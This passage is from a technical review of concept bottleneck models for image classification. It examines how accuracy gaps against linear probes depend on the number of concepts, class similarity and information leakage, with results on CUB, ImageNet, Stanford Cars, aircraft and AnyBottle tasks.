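HypCBM's accuracy gaps are much larger than those of VLG-CBM or De Santis and colleagues' model. With five concepts, it reaches only 17.9% on ImageNet, while the other two exceed 70%. Its backbone is weaker (even a linear probe reaches only 65.4%), but the way it scores concepts probably matters too. HypCBM takes its concept scores directly from the pretrained backbone, while the other two train a concept layer on images from the task. LaBo also uses pretrained scores, and its ImageNet accuracy falls to 24.3%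 with five effective concepts per class.

On CUB, Uyterlinde and colleagues used the dataset's expert attributes as concepts instead of phrases from a language model. HypCBM's accuracy rises from 13.5% with five concepts to 25.8% with 20 and 43.6% with 100. It peaks at 45.3% with about 150 active concepts, roughly half the list, and then falls. They consider this reasonable, because identifying a bird shouldn't require nearly every attribute, and wrongly detected attributes add noise. The Label-free model keeps improving until almost the end of the list, which they take as a sign of leakage. Overfitting could also explain HypCBM's peak, since CUB has only about 30 training images per class.

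They also point out that their backbone may give nearly the same embedding to phrases such as "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather", even when the difference matters for identifying a species. Adding concepts can't help much if the new ones all give similar scores.

The number of classes matters more when concepts are scarce, most clearly when the limit applies to the whole list of concepts. With eight concepts, the accuracy gap is nearly three times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but with 200 concepts the gap on CIFAR-100 is only 2 points. A limit per class weakens this effect because the list grows with the number of classes, and it can even put tasks with few classes at a disadvantage. Under either kind of limit, accuracy often falls as much on CUB as on tasks with many more classes, which suggests that similar classes also need more concepts than a tight limit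 allows.

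## Can a large concept layer close the gap without using the concepts' meaning?

A tight limit on the number of concepts hurts accuracy on tasks with many classes, but many published models have no such limit. They add concepts for each class, so the concept layer widens with the number of classes while the number of features D stays the same. LaBo's backbone, CLIP's ViT-L/14, outputs 768 features in the space shared by images and text. LaBo has about 0.65 concepts per feature on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on CIFAR-100 and, with 50,000 concepts, 65 on ImageNet.

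When there are more concepts than features, the concept scores can preserve all the information in the features, regardless of what the concepts are called. LaBo's gap on ImageNet could be near zero because its phrases describe the 1,000 classes well, or only because 50,000 scores are more than enough to preserve the information in 768 features.

### Two linear steps make one

In many of these models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the features. For example, CLIP's score for a phrase is the dot product of the image's features, scaled to length 1, and the phrase's embedding. The scores are then c = Az, where z holds the features and A is a matrix with one row of D weights per concept. A linear label predictor computes the class totals t = Wc, so t = WAz. The product WA is a single matrix with C rows and D columns, the same shape as the weights of a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues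 call this the linearity problem.

The concept model can therefore represent only classifiers that a linear probe on the same features can also represent, but it may be able to represent all of them. To match a probe with weights V, the label predictor needs weights W such that WA = V. When A has rank D, meaning that the concept directions span the whole feature space, W = V(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ is a solution. This requires at least D concepts, and their meaning doesn't matter.

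Suppose a backbone outputs two features, z₁ and z₂, and a concept layer scores three concepts named "mortgage", "Tuesday" and "oboe" as z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂. An image with features (3, 1) gets concept scores of 4, 2 and 7. If a linear probe computes the total for the class "cardinal" as 2z₁ − z₂, it gives this image a 5. The label predictor can get the same total by weighting the concept scores by 0.5, 1.5 and 0, because 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5. The same weights match the probe on every other image.

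Weights of 3.5, 2.5 and −2 also match the probe on every image. With the first set, "oboe" is irrelevant to cardinals, but with the second it counts strongly against them. Whenever K exceeds D, infinitely many sets of weights give identical predictions. So even if the concepts are sensible, there is no single correct explanation of the predictions, although training with a penalty on the weights will usually select one set.

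LaBo allows only positive weights, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Adding the same constant to every class's weight for a concept raises all the totals equally, so the weights can become positive without changing which class has the highest total.

### When the choice of concepts starts to matter

If K is smaller than D, the concept scores lose some of the information in the features, and the choice of concepts determines which differences between images are kept. For example, with "mortgage" as the only concept, images with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, although the probe gives them totals of 5 and −1.

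The loss can still be small, because only the differences between class scores affect the prediction. A linear classifier for C classes therefore uses at most C − 1 directions in the feature space. Nine perfectly chosen concepts could reproduce a linear probe for CIFAR-10, while ImageNet might need 768. The number needed stops growing at 769 classes, because the feature space has only 768 dimensions. Named concepts rarely align exactly with the right directions, so in practice a model needs more of them.

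A sparse label predictor also breaks the equivalence. If each class could use only one of the three concepts, no weight would produce 2z₁ − z₂. When the concepts span the feature space, D non-zero weights per class are always enough, but a limit of 5 or 30 is far below the 2,048 features of an ordinary ResNet-50. Each class then needs a few concepts that suit it well. A longer list helps even if the concepts are arbitrary, because some will suit the class by chance.

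A non-linear step after the scores has a similar effect. If the model reduced each score to "yes" when positive and "no" otherwise, the images (3, 1) and (1, 0.5) would both become yes, yes, yes. The label predictor could then no longer recover the probe's totals for them, which are 5 and 1.5.

### The theorem on random concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the loss shrinks as the number of random concepts approaches the number of features. Their theorem applies to a linear concept layer whose weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, followed by a linear label predictor. The features' covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For any linear function wᵀz + b of the features, the expected squared error of the best approximation from the K concept scores is at most

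λ(1 − K/D)‖w‖² when K < D, and 0 when K ≥ D,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

In the proof, K random directions span a random K-dimensional subspace of the feature space, which on average contains a fraction K/D of the squared length of w. The label predictor can reproduce the part of w in this subspace exactly but loses the rest. The factor λ covers the worst case, in which the features vary most along the lost directions. With 768 features, 384 random concepts halve the bound and 768 reduce it to zero.

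For C classes, the bound is C times as large only because it sums the errors of C totals. The bound for each class is unchanged, and it still reaches zero at D concepts. A method that adds concepts for every class will therefore exceed D concepts on any task with enough classes.

The theorem concerns errors in the class totals, not accuracy, and assumes the best possible label predictor that can use every concept. A trained predictor can do worse. In the original Label-free experiment, only Places365 and ImageNet had more concepts than features. Without the sparsity limit, the gap nearly vanished on Places365 but was still 2.0 points on ImageNet. The remaining loss on ImageNet may be because the baseline's last layer was trained together with the rest of the network, while the label predictor was trained on frozen features.

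### Random words, random strings and Roman law

Yan and colleagues tested arbitrary concepts on real images. They made each concept by drawing one to five words from the whole English vocabulary, and compared these concepts with phrases from GPT-3. The backbone was CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has 512 features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
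|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.3 | 60.3 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 14.3 | 28.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| Flower-102 | 102 | 3.3 | 28.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| CUB | 200 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet animals | 397 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

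For pets, food and flowers, the last two columns use as many concepts as GPT-3's pool contained instead of 512.

With four concepts, GPT-3's phrases give far higher accuracy than random words on every dataset, though part of their advantage may come from the search that selected them. With 512, they lead by less than 1 point on average. The largest difference is 2.9 points, on CUB, so "the same as random words" is a slight exaggeration for that dataset. Yan and colleagues also tested intermediate sizes on CUB, and found that random words still did well with 256 concepts but their accuracy fell sharply with 64.

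Yan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another, so that 512 of them preserve all the information in 512 features. Preserving the information doesn't require right angles, but the embeddings do have to point in different enough directions. A third list of concepts, which combined one to three random colours with the word "wings", as in "red wings" or "yellow wings", illustrates this. These phrases have similar embeddings, and long lists of them did worse than random words. Short lists of them did better, presumably because wing colours are at least relevant to birds.

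A model with as many concepts as image features doesn't always match a classifier trained on those features either. With 512 of GPT-3's phrases as concepts, the model was 2.1 points less accurate than the classifier on Flower-102 but 0.3 points more accurate on the 397 ImageNet animals.

Tapli and colleagues went further and used concepts unrelated to the images. One list contained 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and the other contained terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. A vision-language model scored every image for these concepts, and a linear layer on a ResNet-50 learned to predict the scores. Linear models using either list exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet-100, so the explanation for recognizing an animal could be a term such as "jurisprudentes".

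Their remedy is to put a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes the concept scores. This version was about 25 points less accurate with the random strings than with relevant concepts, and its results varied more between runs. The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. In a separate comparison, removing it raised accuracy from 82.27% to 87.96%.

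The 25-point drop is good evidence that this model depends on its concepts, but the ReLU doesn't make leakage impossible. The last step before the concept scores is still linear, so a wide concept layer can pass on whatever the hidden layer contains. With random strings, the model still classified roughly 60% of images correctly, whereas guessing among 100 classes would get 1% right. Tapli and colleagues also train their final model to imitate a linear probe, and acknowledge that researchers still need to check such models for leakage.

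### Random concepts with few weights

Srivastava and colleagues proposed limiting the number of effective concepts per class, partly to control leakage. To test the limit, they trained sparse label predictors on untrained concept layers with random weights and 512 to 4,096 concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent with five effective concepts per class.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
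|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |

With CLIP's ResNet-50, the limit mostly works as intended. The random layer is less accurate than both concept models on every dataset, and the Label-free model's lead over it grows from 16 points on CIFAR-10 to 27 on CIFAR-100 and 35 on ImageNet. On CUB the lead is only 6 points, so most of the Label-free model's accuracy there doesn't require meaningful concepts.

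The limit lowers accuracy much less when the backbone has already learned the classes. On the network trained on birds, the random layer reaches 68.9%, 15 points above the Label-free model and 8 points below the unconstrained baseline. This is probably because each species already forms a tight cluster in the features, so a few arbitrary directions are enough to pick it out.

A looser limit on weights per class also narrows the difference. Srivastava and colleagues report average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Without the limit of 5, the average on the network trained on ImageNet works out to 66.1% for the random layer and 69.4% for the Label-free model, a difference of 3.4 points. The original Label-free experiment used this kind of backbone with 25 to 35 weights per class, so most of its 71.95% accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence about the quality of the concepts. On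 CLIP's ResNet-50, the Label-free model is still about 20 points ahead by the same calculation.

### Is leakage always a fault?

Class information can get past the named concepts even through a narrow layer. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score trained to predict a concept can also encode other things. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image. They add a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept's label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which leaves little variation that could encode anything else.

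Even a layer of 112 concepts can carry information beyond the concepts' meaning. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers to identify bird species from the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. A concept bottleneck model with scores for the same 112 attributes reached 72.6%. The annotations are noisy and leave out shades of colour and shape, so a model could exceed 37.5% using only the concepts' meaning. But much of the extra accuracy came from parts of the picture that a concept doesn't describe. When the audit restricted each score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the scores fell from 72% to 43%.

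*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes a serious argument for allowing some leakage, because most concept lists are incomplete. If a list omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognize reptiles. A list C is complete if I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the image X reveals almost nothing more about the class Y once the true concepts are known. If the list is incomplete, a model can recover the lost accuracy only by using information that the concepts don't express.

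Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, each concept's representation must split into a part for the concept itself and a residual, and the residuals R must supply the information about the class Y that the concepts C lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input. Second, everything a concept contributes to identifying the class must be in the concept's own part, which is the part a person changes when correcting the model. A correction then has its intended effect without erasing the information in the residuals.

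To test the idea, he cut CUB's list to 22 concepts and added 500 unnamed scores. During training, an extra loss penalized wrong predictions made with all 22 concepts set to their true values. This model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two recognized the concepts about equally well, but the model with unnamed scores gained more from corrections. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each class, nearly as many as two training runs of the leak-free model shared. Without the extra loss, they shared 2.0.

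The overlap in weights is less reassuring than it looks, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that, without suitable training, leaky models can stop responding to corrections, and that leakage may lead a model to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. He accepts that such a model explains its predictions only partially, but argues that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts explains its own no better and is much less accurate.

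The CUB audit accepts that some leakage can be useful, but argues that accuracy shouldn't be credited to the concepts until its source is known. In one test, the audit blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and ran a concept embedding model, one of the leaky designs that Espinosa Zarlenga defends. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034. The scores would have misled a user by showing almost no reason for the change.

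Espinosa Zarlenga has a strong case if the aim is the most accurate model that a person can still correct. But leakage makes the accuracy gap a poor measure of whether named concepts can distinguish the classes. With more classes, the named concepts probably miss more distinctions, but a model that uses unnamed information to make those distinctions will show no growing gap.

### What a near-zero gap on ImageNet can show

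LaBo's result on ImageNet shows that a concept layer doesn't have to reduce accuracy, even on a task with 1,000 classes. Its 50,000 phrases preserve the differences between images that a linear classifier needs.

High accuracy with a large concept layer can't establish that the phrases' meanings separate the classes, because 50,000 random phrases could mathematically do equally well if their embeddings are varied enough. The same doubt applies to Gong and colleagues' model, which uses 650 or more concepts per image. A gap that shrinks between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may also do so because the model goes from having fewer concepts than features to having many more.

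A better test compares the named concepts with random ones, keeping the backbone, the number of concepts and the sparsity limit the same. On the ImageNet-trained network, the Label-free model beats a random layer of similar size by 19 points with five effective concepts per class, but by about 3 points with 10 to 30. This comparison can still mislead if the concept labels depend on the class. De Santis and colleagues identify this dependence as a source of leakage in VLG-CBM.

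## What do the bird, car and aircraft benchmarks show?

Datasets of birds, cars and aircraft are the usual tests for classes that look alike. CUB, which covers 200 bird species, has been the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models since 2020. It is the only one of the three datasets in which people labeled attributes on every photograph.

### Three ways to train a bird model

Koh and colleagues trained their bird model in three ways. For the independent version, they trained the two stages separately, using the true concept labels as input to the label predictor. For the sequential version, they trained the concept stage first, then trained the label predictor on its scores. For the joint version, they trained both stages at once on the species loss plus 0.01 times the concept loss, so training could adjust the concept scores to improve species prediction.

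The backbone was Inception-v3, which they trained further on birds. The baseline is the same network without any training on concepts.

| Model | Species error | Gap in points | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | | |
| Joint | 19.9% | 2.4 | 14% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 6.5 | 37% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 6.8 | 39% |

Accuracy falls only when the prediction has to pass through numbers that match the concepts. The narrow layer doesn't cause the loss, because the standard network also has a layer of 112 numbers, and removing it only changed the error to 17.3%. Learning the concepts doesn't cause it either. When Koh and colleagues made them an extra training task, without forcing the prediction through them, the error fell to 16.2%.

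The joint model's gap doubled to 4.9 points when the label predictor received probabilities instead of unbounded scores. Koh and colleagues suspect that converting the scores to probabilities made training harder. Unbounded scores may also allow more leakage.

The 2.4-point gap is weak evidence that the concepts can tell 200 similar species apart, even though it looks small. Because the labels were set by majority vote within each species, all images of a species have the same 112 labels. A model that recognizes the species by any means can therefore predict those labels. Once it has identified a cardinal, it can score the crest as present even if a branch hides it. The concept stage matched about 97% of the labels, but it could have done so without detecting each attribute in the image.

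The gap also depends on the backgrounds in the photographs. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint and independent models had an error of 48.2%, a gap of −14.5 points. Many species share each concept, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the concept stage less likely to rely on any of them.

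### What the marked attributes can identify

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) compared the shared labels with the marks annotators made on each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on 84% when the annotator was certain. A concept stage that reproduced exactly what the annotators saw would therefore match about 82% of the shared labels, so to reach 97% it has to predict what is typical of the species, even when it isn't visible in the photograph. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the vote had removed, for instance because it occurs in only one sex.

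A small neural network was the best classifier trained on those marks alone, identifying 37.5% of the birds. Logistic regression and decision trees did slightly worse, so the choice of classifier is probably not what limits the result. Because a single paid worker marked each image and made mistakes, the authors call 37% the centre of a "reference band" and warn against treating it as a ceiling.

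Earlier results from Yan, Wang and colleagues support this caution. Their linear classifier used all 312 of CUB's original attributes instead of 112, and reached 47.4%. Replacing the human annotations with CLIP's scores for the same attributes raised accuracy to 52.6%, and using 312 phrases from GPT-3 raised it to 65.2%. A linear probe on this backbone reaches about 75.5%, so the GPT-3 phrases still leave a gap of about 10 points.

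Training on the concept labels marked for each image also makes concept models less accurate. In the audit, the joint model's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%, and the concept embedding model's fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. An unconstrained baseline doesn't use concept labels, so the change of labels alone widens the gap by about 14 points for the joint model and 9 for the concept embedding model.

To restrict each concept score to a small patch, the audit replaced a ResNet-50, which can use the whole bird, with versions of BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small square of the image. The table gives the percentage of concept labels each network matched and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its concept scores.

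| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

The size of the drop in species accuracy is uncertain because the networks may differ in more than patch size. Small patches also can't contain a whole wing pattern, so part of the drop comes from losing legitimate evidence.

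Even scores limited to 33 × 33 pixels often came from the wrong part of the image. The strongest patch lay near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head concepts, but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. A bird's head is a good indicator of its species, so the network had learned to predict tail colour from the head. Training on the marks for each image changed these figures to 59%, 46% and 8%.

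### Birds whose concepts define the classes

CUB's attributes don't fully describe its species. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tested concept models on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. The concepts are 26 part variants, including four beaks and nine tails, and each of the 50 classes is a combination of these variants. A model that reads every concept correctly should therefore be able to identify the class.

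The next table compares five models on CUB and FunnyBirds, all of which use CLIP's ViT-L/14. The CUB models learned from each image's own annotations for all 312 attributes. The linear probe reaches 84.4% on CUB and 78.8% on FunnyBirds. Mean average precision measures concept recognition, and is 100 if every image that shows a concept scores higher for it than every image that doesn't.

| Model | Concept recognition, CUB | Gap, CUB | Concept recognition, FunnyBirds | Gap, FunnyBirds |
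|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, labeled concepts | 23.1 | 1.9 | 57.4 | 19.9 |
| Sequential | 28.2 | 4.7 | 66.6 | 14.7 |
| Minimal-CBM | 28.8 | 23.0 | 93.4 | −6.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 30.2 | 4.8 | 95.4 | −5.7 |
| Joint | 31.6 | 27.3 | 73.1 | −2.5 |

On FunnyBirds, models that recognize concepts better tend to have smaller accuracy gaps, and three of the five models beat the linear probe. On CUB, the relation is nearly reversed. The post-hoc model recognizes concepts worst and has the smallest gap, while the joint model recognizes them best and has the largest.

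Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal-CBM uses a penalty to discourage each score from carrying information beyond its concept. It loses 23 points on CUB but beats the probe by almost 7 on FunnyBirds. This suggests that similar classes don't have to reduce accuracy if the concepts capture the differences between them, and that much of concept models' accuracy on CUB comes from information beyond the concepts.

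However, this comparison covers only five models. Their concept recognition on CUB varies by less than nine points, and noisy concept labels lower all of their scores. FunnyBirds also has 900 training images per class, compared with 20 for CUB in this experiment. The joint model had the smallest gap in Koh and colleagues' experiment but has the largest here, so its result evidently depends on the backbone, the labels or the training settings.

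Koh and colleagues' other task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays. Radiologists assign the grade using concepts such as bone spurs, so the concepts largely determine the answer, as they do on FunnyBirds. All three concept models were at least as accurate as the standard network.

Yan, Feng and colleagues' own model, EA-CBM, reaches 75.5% on CUB when the last block of the backbone is frozen, as it is for the linear probe. That is 8.9 points below the probe. When they retrained that block, EA-CBM reached 86.0%, 1.6 points above the probe.

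EA-CBM also learns from the locations of the bird's parts. This training raised the share of cases in which the strongest evidence for a concept lay near the correct part from 17.8% to 98.4%. Species accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.2% to 85.9%, so it did not show whether the evidence was in the right place.

### Stanford Cars

Each of the 196 classes in Stanford Cars combines a make, model, body style and year, as in "Jeep Liberty SUV 2012". The photographs aren't labeled with attributes, so researchers take the concepts from language models.

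Yan, Wang and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/32 and measured 79.95% accuracy on cars for a classifier trained on the image features. Their concept model was 66.5 points less accurate with four GPT-3 phrases and 4.8 points less accurate with 512. Since 512 random phrases did equally well, a lack of good words for cars can't explain the remaining gap, which probably has more to do with how the classifier was trained.

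Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a comparison on a network trained on cars in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They asked GPT-4o for visible exterior features of a car, each combining an attribute and a part, such as "orange headlight". In the prompt, they ruled out "halogen headlight" because a photograph doesn't show the type of bulb. GPT-4o then chose the features that belong to each class.

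The paper's own model, LCBM, is designed to base each concept score on the right part of the image. It cuts the image into patches, uses CLIP to find the concepts that best fit each patch, and learns a typical set of features for each concept. An extra loss then pushes each concept score to depend on the patches that resemble those features.

For each dataset, all the models in the table use the same concept list and a ResNet-50 backbone. The unconstrained network reaches 83.48% on cars and 78.25% on birds.

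| Model | Gap, Cars | Growth in errors, Cars | Gap, CUB | Growth in errors, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 13.3 | 81% | 5.0 | 23% |
| LCBM | 4.2 | 25% | 3.0 | 14% |
| VLG-CBM | 2.2 | 13% | 1.7 | 8% |

All three models lose more accuracy on cars than on birds, although the two datasets have almost the same number of classes. The difference is largest for the Label-free model, whose filters removed some concepts the other models used. The comparison is less exact for LCBM, because its backbone had already learned the car classes but not the bird classes.

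VLG-CBM has the smallest gaps, but its concept labels depend on the class. De Santis and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because they consider it "effectively a black-box". Jeon and colleagues' tests on cars also cast doubt on its concepts. They marked the car parts in 300 photographs and checked whether the area that most influenced a concept's score contained the part the concept describes. It did for 21% of VLG-CBM's concepts, 38% of the Label-free model's and 72% of LCBM's. When they blacked out the part, VLG-CBM's concept scores kept 91% of their value on average.

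LCBM's loss of 4.2 points is probably a better estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by classifying cars by visible parts. The estimate is still imperfect, because LCBM's scores also kept 82% of their value after the part was removed.

### Which differences can be put into words?

A trained label predictor can make use of almost any phrase, so its accuracy reveals little about how well the phrases describe the classes. Classification without training images is a stricter test. Yan, Wang and colleagues had CLIP match photographs either to class names or to descriptive phrases without the names. The table gives accuracy in percent.

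| Dataset | Classes | Class names | Phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.5 | 30.1 |
| Flower-102 | 102 | 60.2 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet animals | 397 | 59.4 | 9.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 57.9 | 5.4 |

With the phrases, CLIP retains more than half of the accuracy it achieves with class names on CIFAR-100, but less than a tenth on cars. The number of classes can't explain this difference, since Flower-102 has about as many classes as CIFAR-100 and loses far more accuracy. However, the results depend on CLIP as well as on the phrases, and CLIP's training data probably includes many photographs captioned "Jeep Liberty" but few with captions that describe the shape of the headlights.

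Without training on CUB's birds, the concept model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* correctly identifies 36.3% of them, compared with 62.3% for CLIP itself. The two models' accuracies are close on the other datasets in that comparison.

Longer descriptions may capture more of what distinguishes birds. Cagliyan (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, trained a classifier whose only input is a caption of the image written by a multimodal language model. It reaches 76.9% accuracy on CUB. Without a matched baseline, the accuracy gap can't be calculated, but the result is about twice the accuracy that the audit obtained from the annotators' 112 marks. Some of the difference may come from the captioning model recognizing the species and describing what such birds usually look like.

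For cars, some distinctions are easy to name. The dataset contains both a coupe and a convertible version of the Aston Martin V8 Vantage, which the feature "fabric roof" can separate. It also contains the 2007 and 2012 Audi S4 sedans. The model year itself isn't visible, so a concept model needs features that describe what the manufacturer changed, such as the shape of the lights or the grille. If GPT-4o gives both years the same list of features, none of those features can tell them apart by its meaning. Some changes are also matters of degree, and a feature like "slightly wider grille" makes sense only in comparison with the other car.

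Aircraft variants pose a related problem. The number and position of the engines are easy to describe but are the same on a Boeing 737-700 and a 737-800. The 800 is longer, which is hard to judge from an angle, and has two emergency exits over each wing instead of one. A person can count the exits in a sharp photograph, but CLIP's ViT-L/14 normally reduces an image to 224 pixels across, so an exit is about three pixels wide even when the plane fills the frame. The backbone may therefore be unable to detect the exits, even though they can be described in words.

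### Comparing the three

The next table lists accuracy gaps, in percentage points, from experiments that cover at least two of the three domains. The figures for CLIP's ViT-L/14 come from the eleven-dataset comparison and all use the same linear probe.

| Model and backbone | Birds (200 classes) | Cars (196) | Aircraft (102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GPT-3 phrases, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 7.9 | 4.8 | – |
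| Label-free, trained ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 13.3 | – |
| LCBM, trained ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 4.2 | – |
| VLG-CBM, trained ResNet-50 | 1.7 | 2.2 | – |
| Res-CBM, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.3 | – | 9.4 |
| LaBo, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.6 | – | 2.6 |
| V2C-CBM, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.4 | – | 3.3 |
| Gong and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 | −0.3 | – | 1.1 |

In every row but the first, the bird gap is smaller than or equal to the car gap. The aircraft gaps match or exceed the bird gaps, although there are half as many aircraft classes. A likely reason is that birdwatchers have long identified species by the colours and patterns of named body parts, and language models have been trained on their guides. Descriptions of how one model year differs from the next are probably rarer.

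However, the ranking of birds and aircraft depends on the measure. LaBo is 2.6 points less accurate than the linear probe on both, but that means 17% more errors on birds and 7% more on aircraft, because the linear probe identifies 84.5% of the birds and only 64% of the aircraft. CLIP's features seem to miss many of the differences between aircraft, and a concept model can't lose information that its backbone doesn't supply. A backbone trained on aircraft might show a larger gap, as the network trained on cars did for the Label-free model.

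The aircraft evidence is the weakest because all four gaps come from the same backbone and baseline score. Part of the 1.1 points that Gong and colleagues' model loses may also come from the projection step, which the baseline skips. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) also includes aircraft, but it reuses LaBo's concept lists and the same backbone, so it wouldn't be an independent test of the vocabulary either.

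Several concept models for cars use a trained network, but the one with the smallest accuracy gap has labels that depend on the class. Neither the car nor the aircraft benchmark has attributes marked for each photograph, so nobody can repeat the audit's main test on them and measure how many classes the true concepts would identify.

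## Does the gap grow when classes look more alike but their number stays the same?

*AnyBottle* uses two ten-class tasks taken from ImageNet, with the same backbone and the same kind of baseline for both. The classes in Imagenette are unlike objects, while those in Dogs-10 are dog breeds. This pair comes closer to isolating the effect of similarity than the bird, car and aircraft datasets, which have similar classes but also have few training images per class and their own concept lists.

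The concept model needed 34 concepts for the unlike classes and 37 for the dogs. It slightly beat the baseline on the unlike classes, with an accuracy gap of −0.3 points, and trailed it by 1.8 points on the dogs. This is consistent with the gap growing as classes look more alike, but the difference is small and does not appear in every version of the experiment.

### Adding concepts where two models disagree

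The baseline, or teacher, is a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the backbone's features. The candidate concepts are 8,192 patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the features of small image patches. The autoencoder is trained on a large general collection of images, then fine-tuned for each task so that replacing the original features with its reconstructions changes the teacher's predictions as little as possible. An image's score for a concept is the concept's highest activation in any patch.

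*AnyBottle* then adds one concept at a time. In each round, it approximates the teacher's class scores as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The part that this sum misses is the residual R, which has a row for every image and a column for every class. The method takes the images with the largest residuals and looks for "blind spots", patches that influence the teacher but not the concept model. Patterns that are strongly active in enough of these blind spots become candidates, and each gets the score

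s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖,

where c lists the candidate's activations on all images. The score is high if the activations rise and fall with the errors that remain. The best candidate joins the list, the label predictor is retrained, and the next round begins. On Imagenette, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

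The search ends when the concept model comes close enough to the teacher on held-out images or when further concepts stop helping. A harder task can therefore end up with a longer list of concepts.

An automated agent proposes a name for each pattern only after the pattern has been chosen, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head" for one of the dog concepts. A pattern can therefore enter the model even if no phrase describes it well. The dog result is evidence about whether a few dozen visual patterns can separate the breeds, which is easier than separating them with words.

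### How solid is the dog result?

The next table shows the results for all six image tasks, with both graded and yes-or-no concept scores. Gaps are in points, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Classes | Concepts, graded | Gap, graded | Concepts, yes-or-no | Gap, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (unlike classes) | 10 | 34 | −0.3 | 90 | −0.1 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | 1.8 | 89 | −0.3 |
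| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | −0.3 | 141 | 0.9 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | 0.3 | 79 | 1.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | −1.1 | 335 | −0.7 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | 2.2 | 465 | 4.6 |

With yes-or-no concept scores, the accuracy gap on dog breeds disappears. Yes-or-no scores carry less information than graded ones, so if concepts couldn't capture the differences between breeds, the yes-or-no version should have lost more accuracy. It makes up for the lost information with a longer list of concepts, but it needs an equally long list for classes that look less alike.

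The 1.8-point gap is less certain than its standard deviation of 0.3 points across the three runs suggests, because all three runs use the same 500 test images, 50 per class from ImageNet. The gap amounts to nine of those images. If there were 40 images that only one of the two models classified correctly, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the models by about six images.

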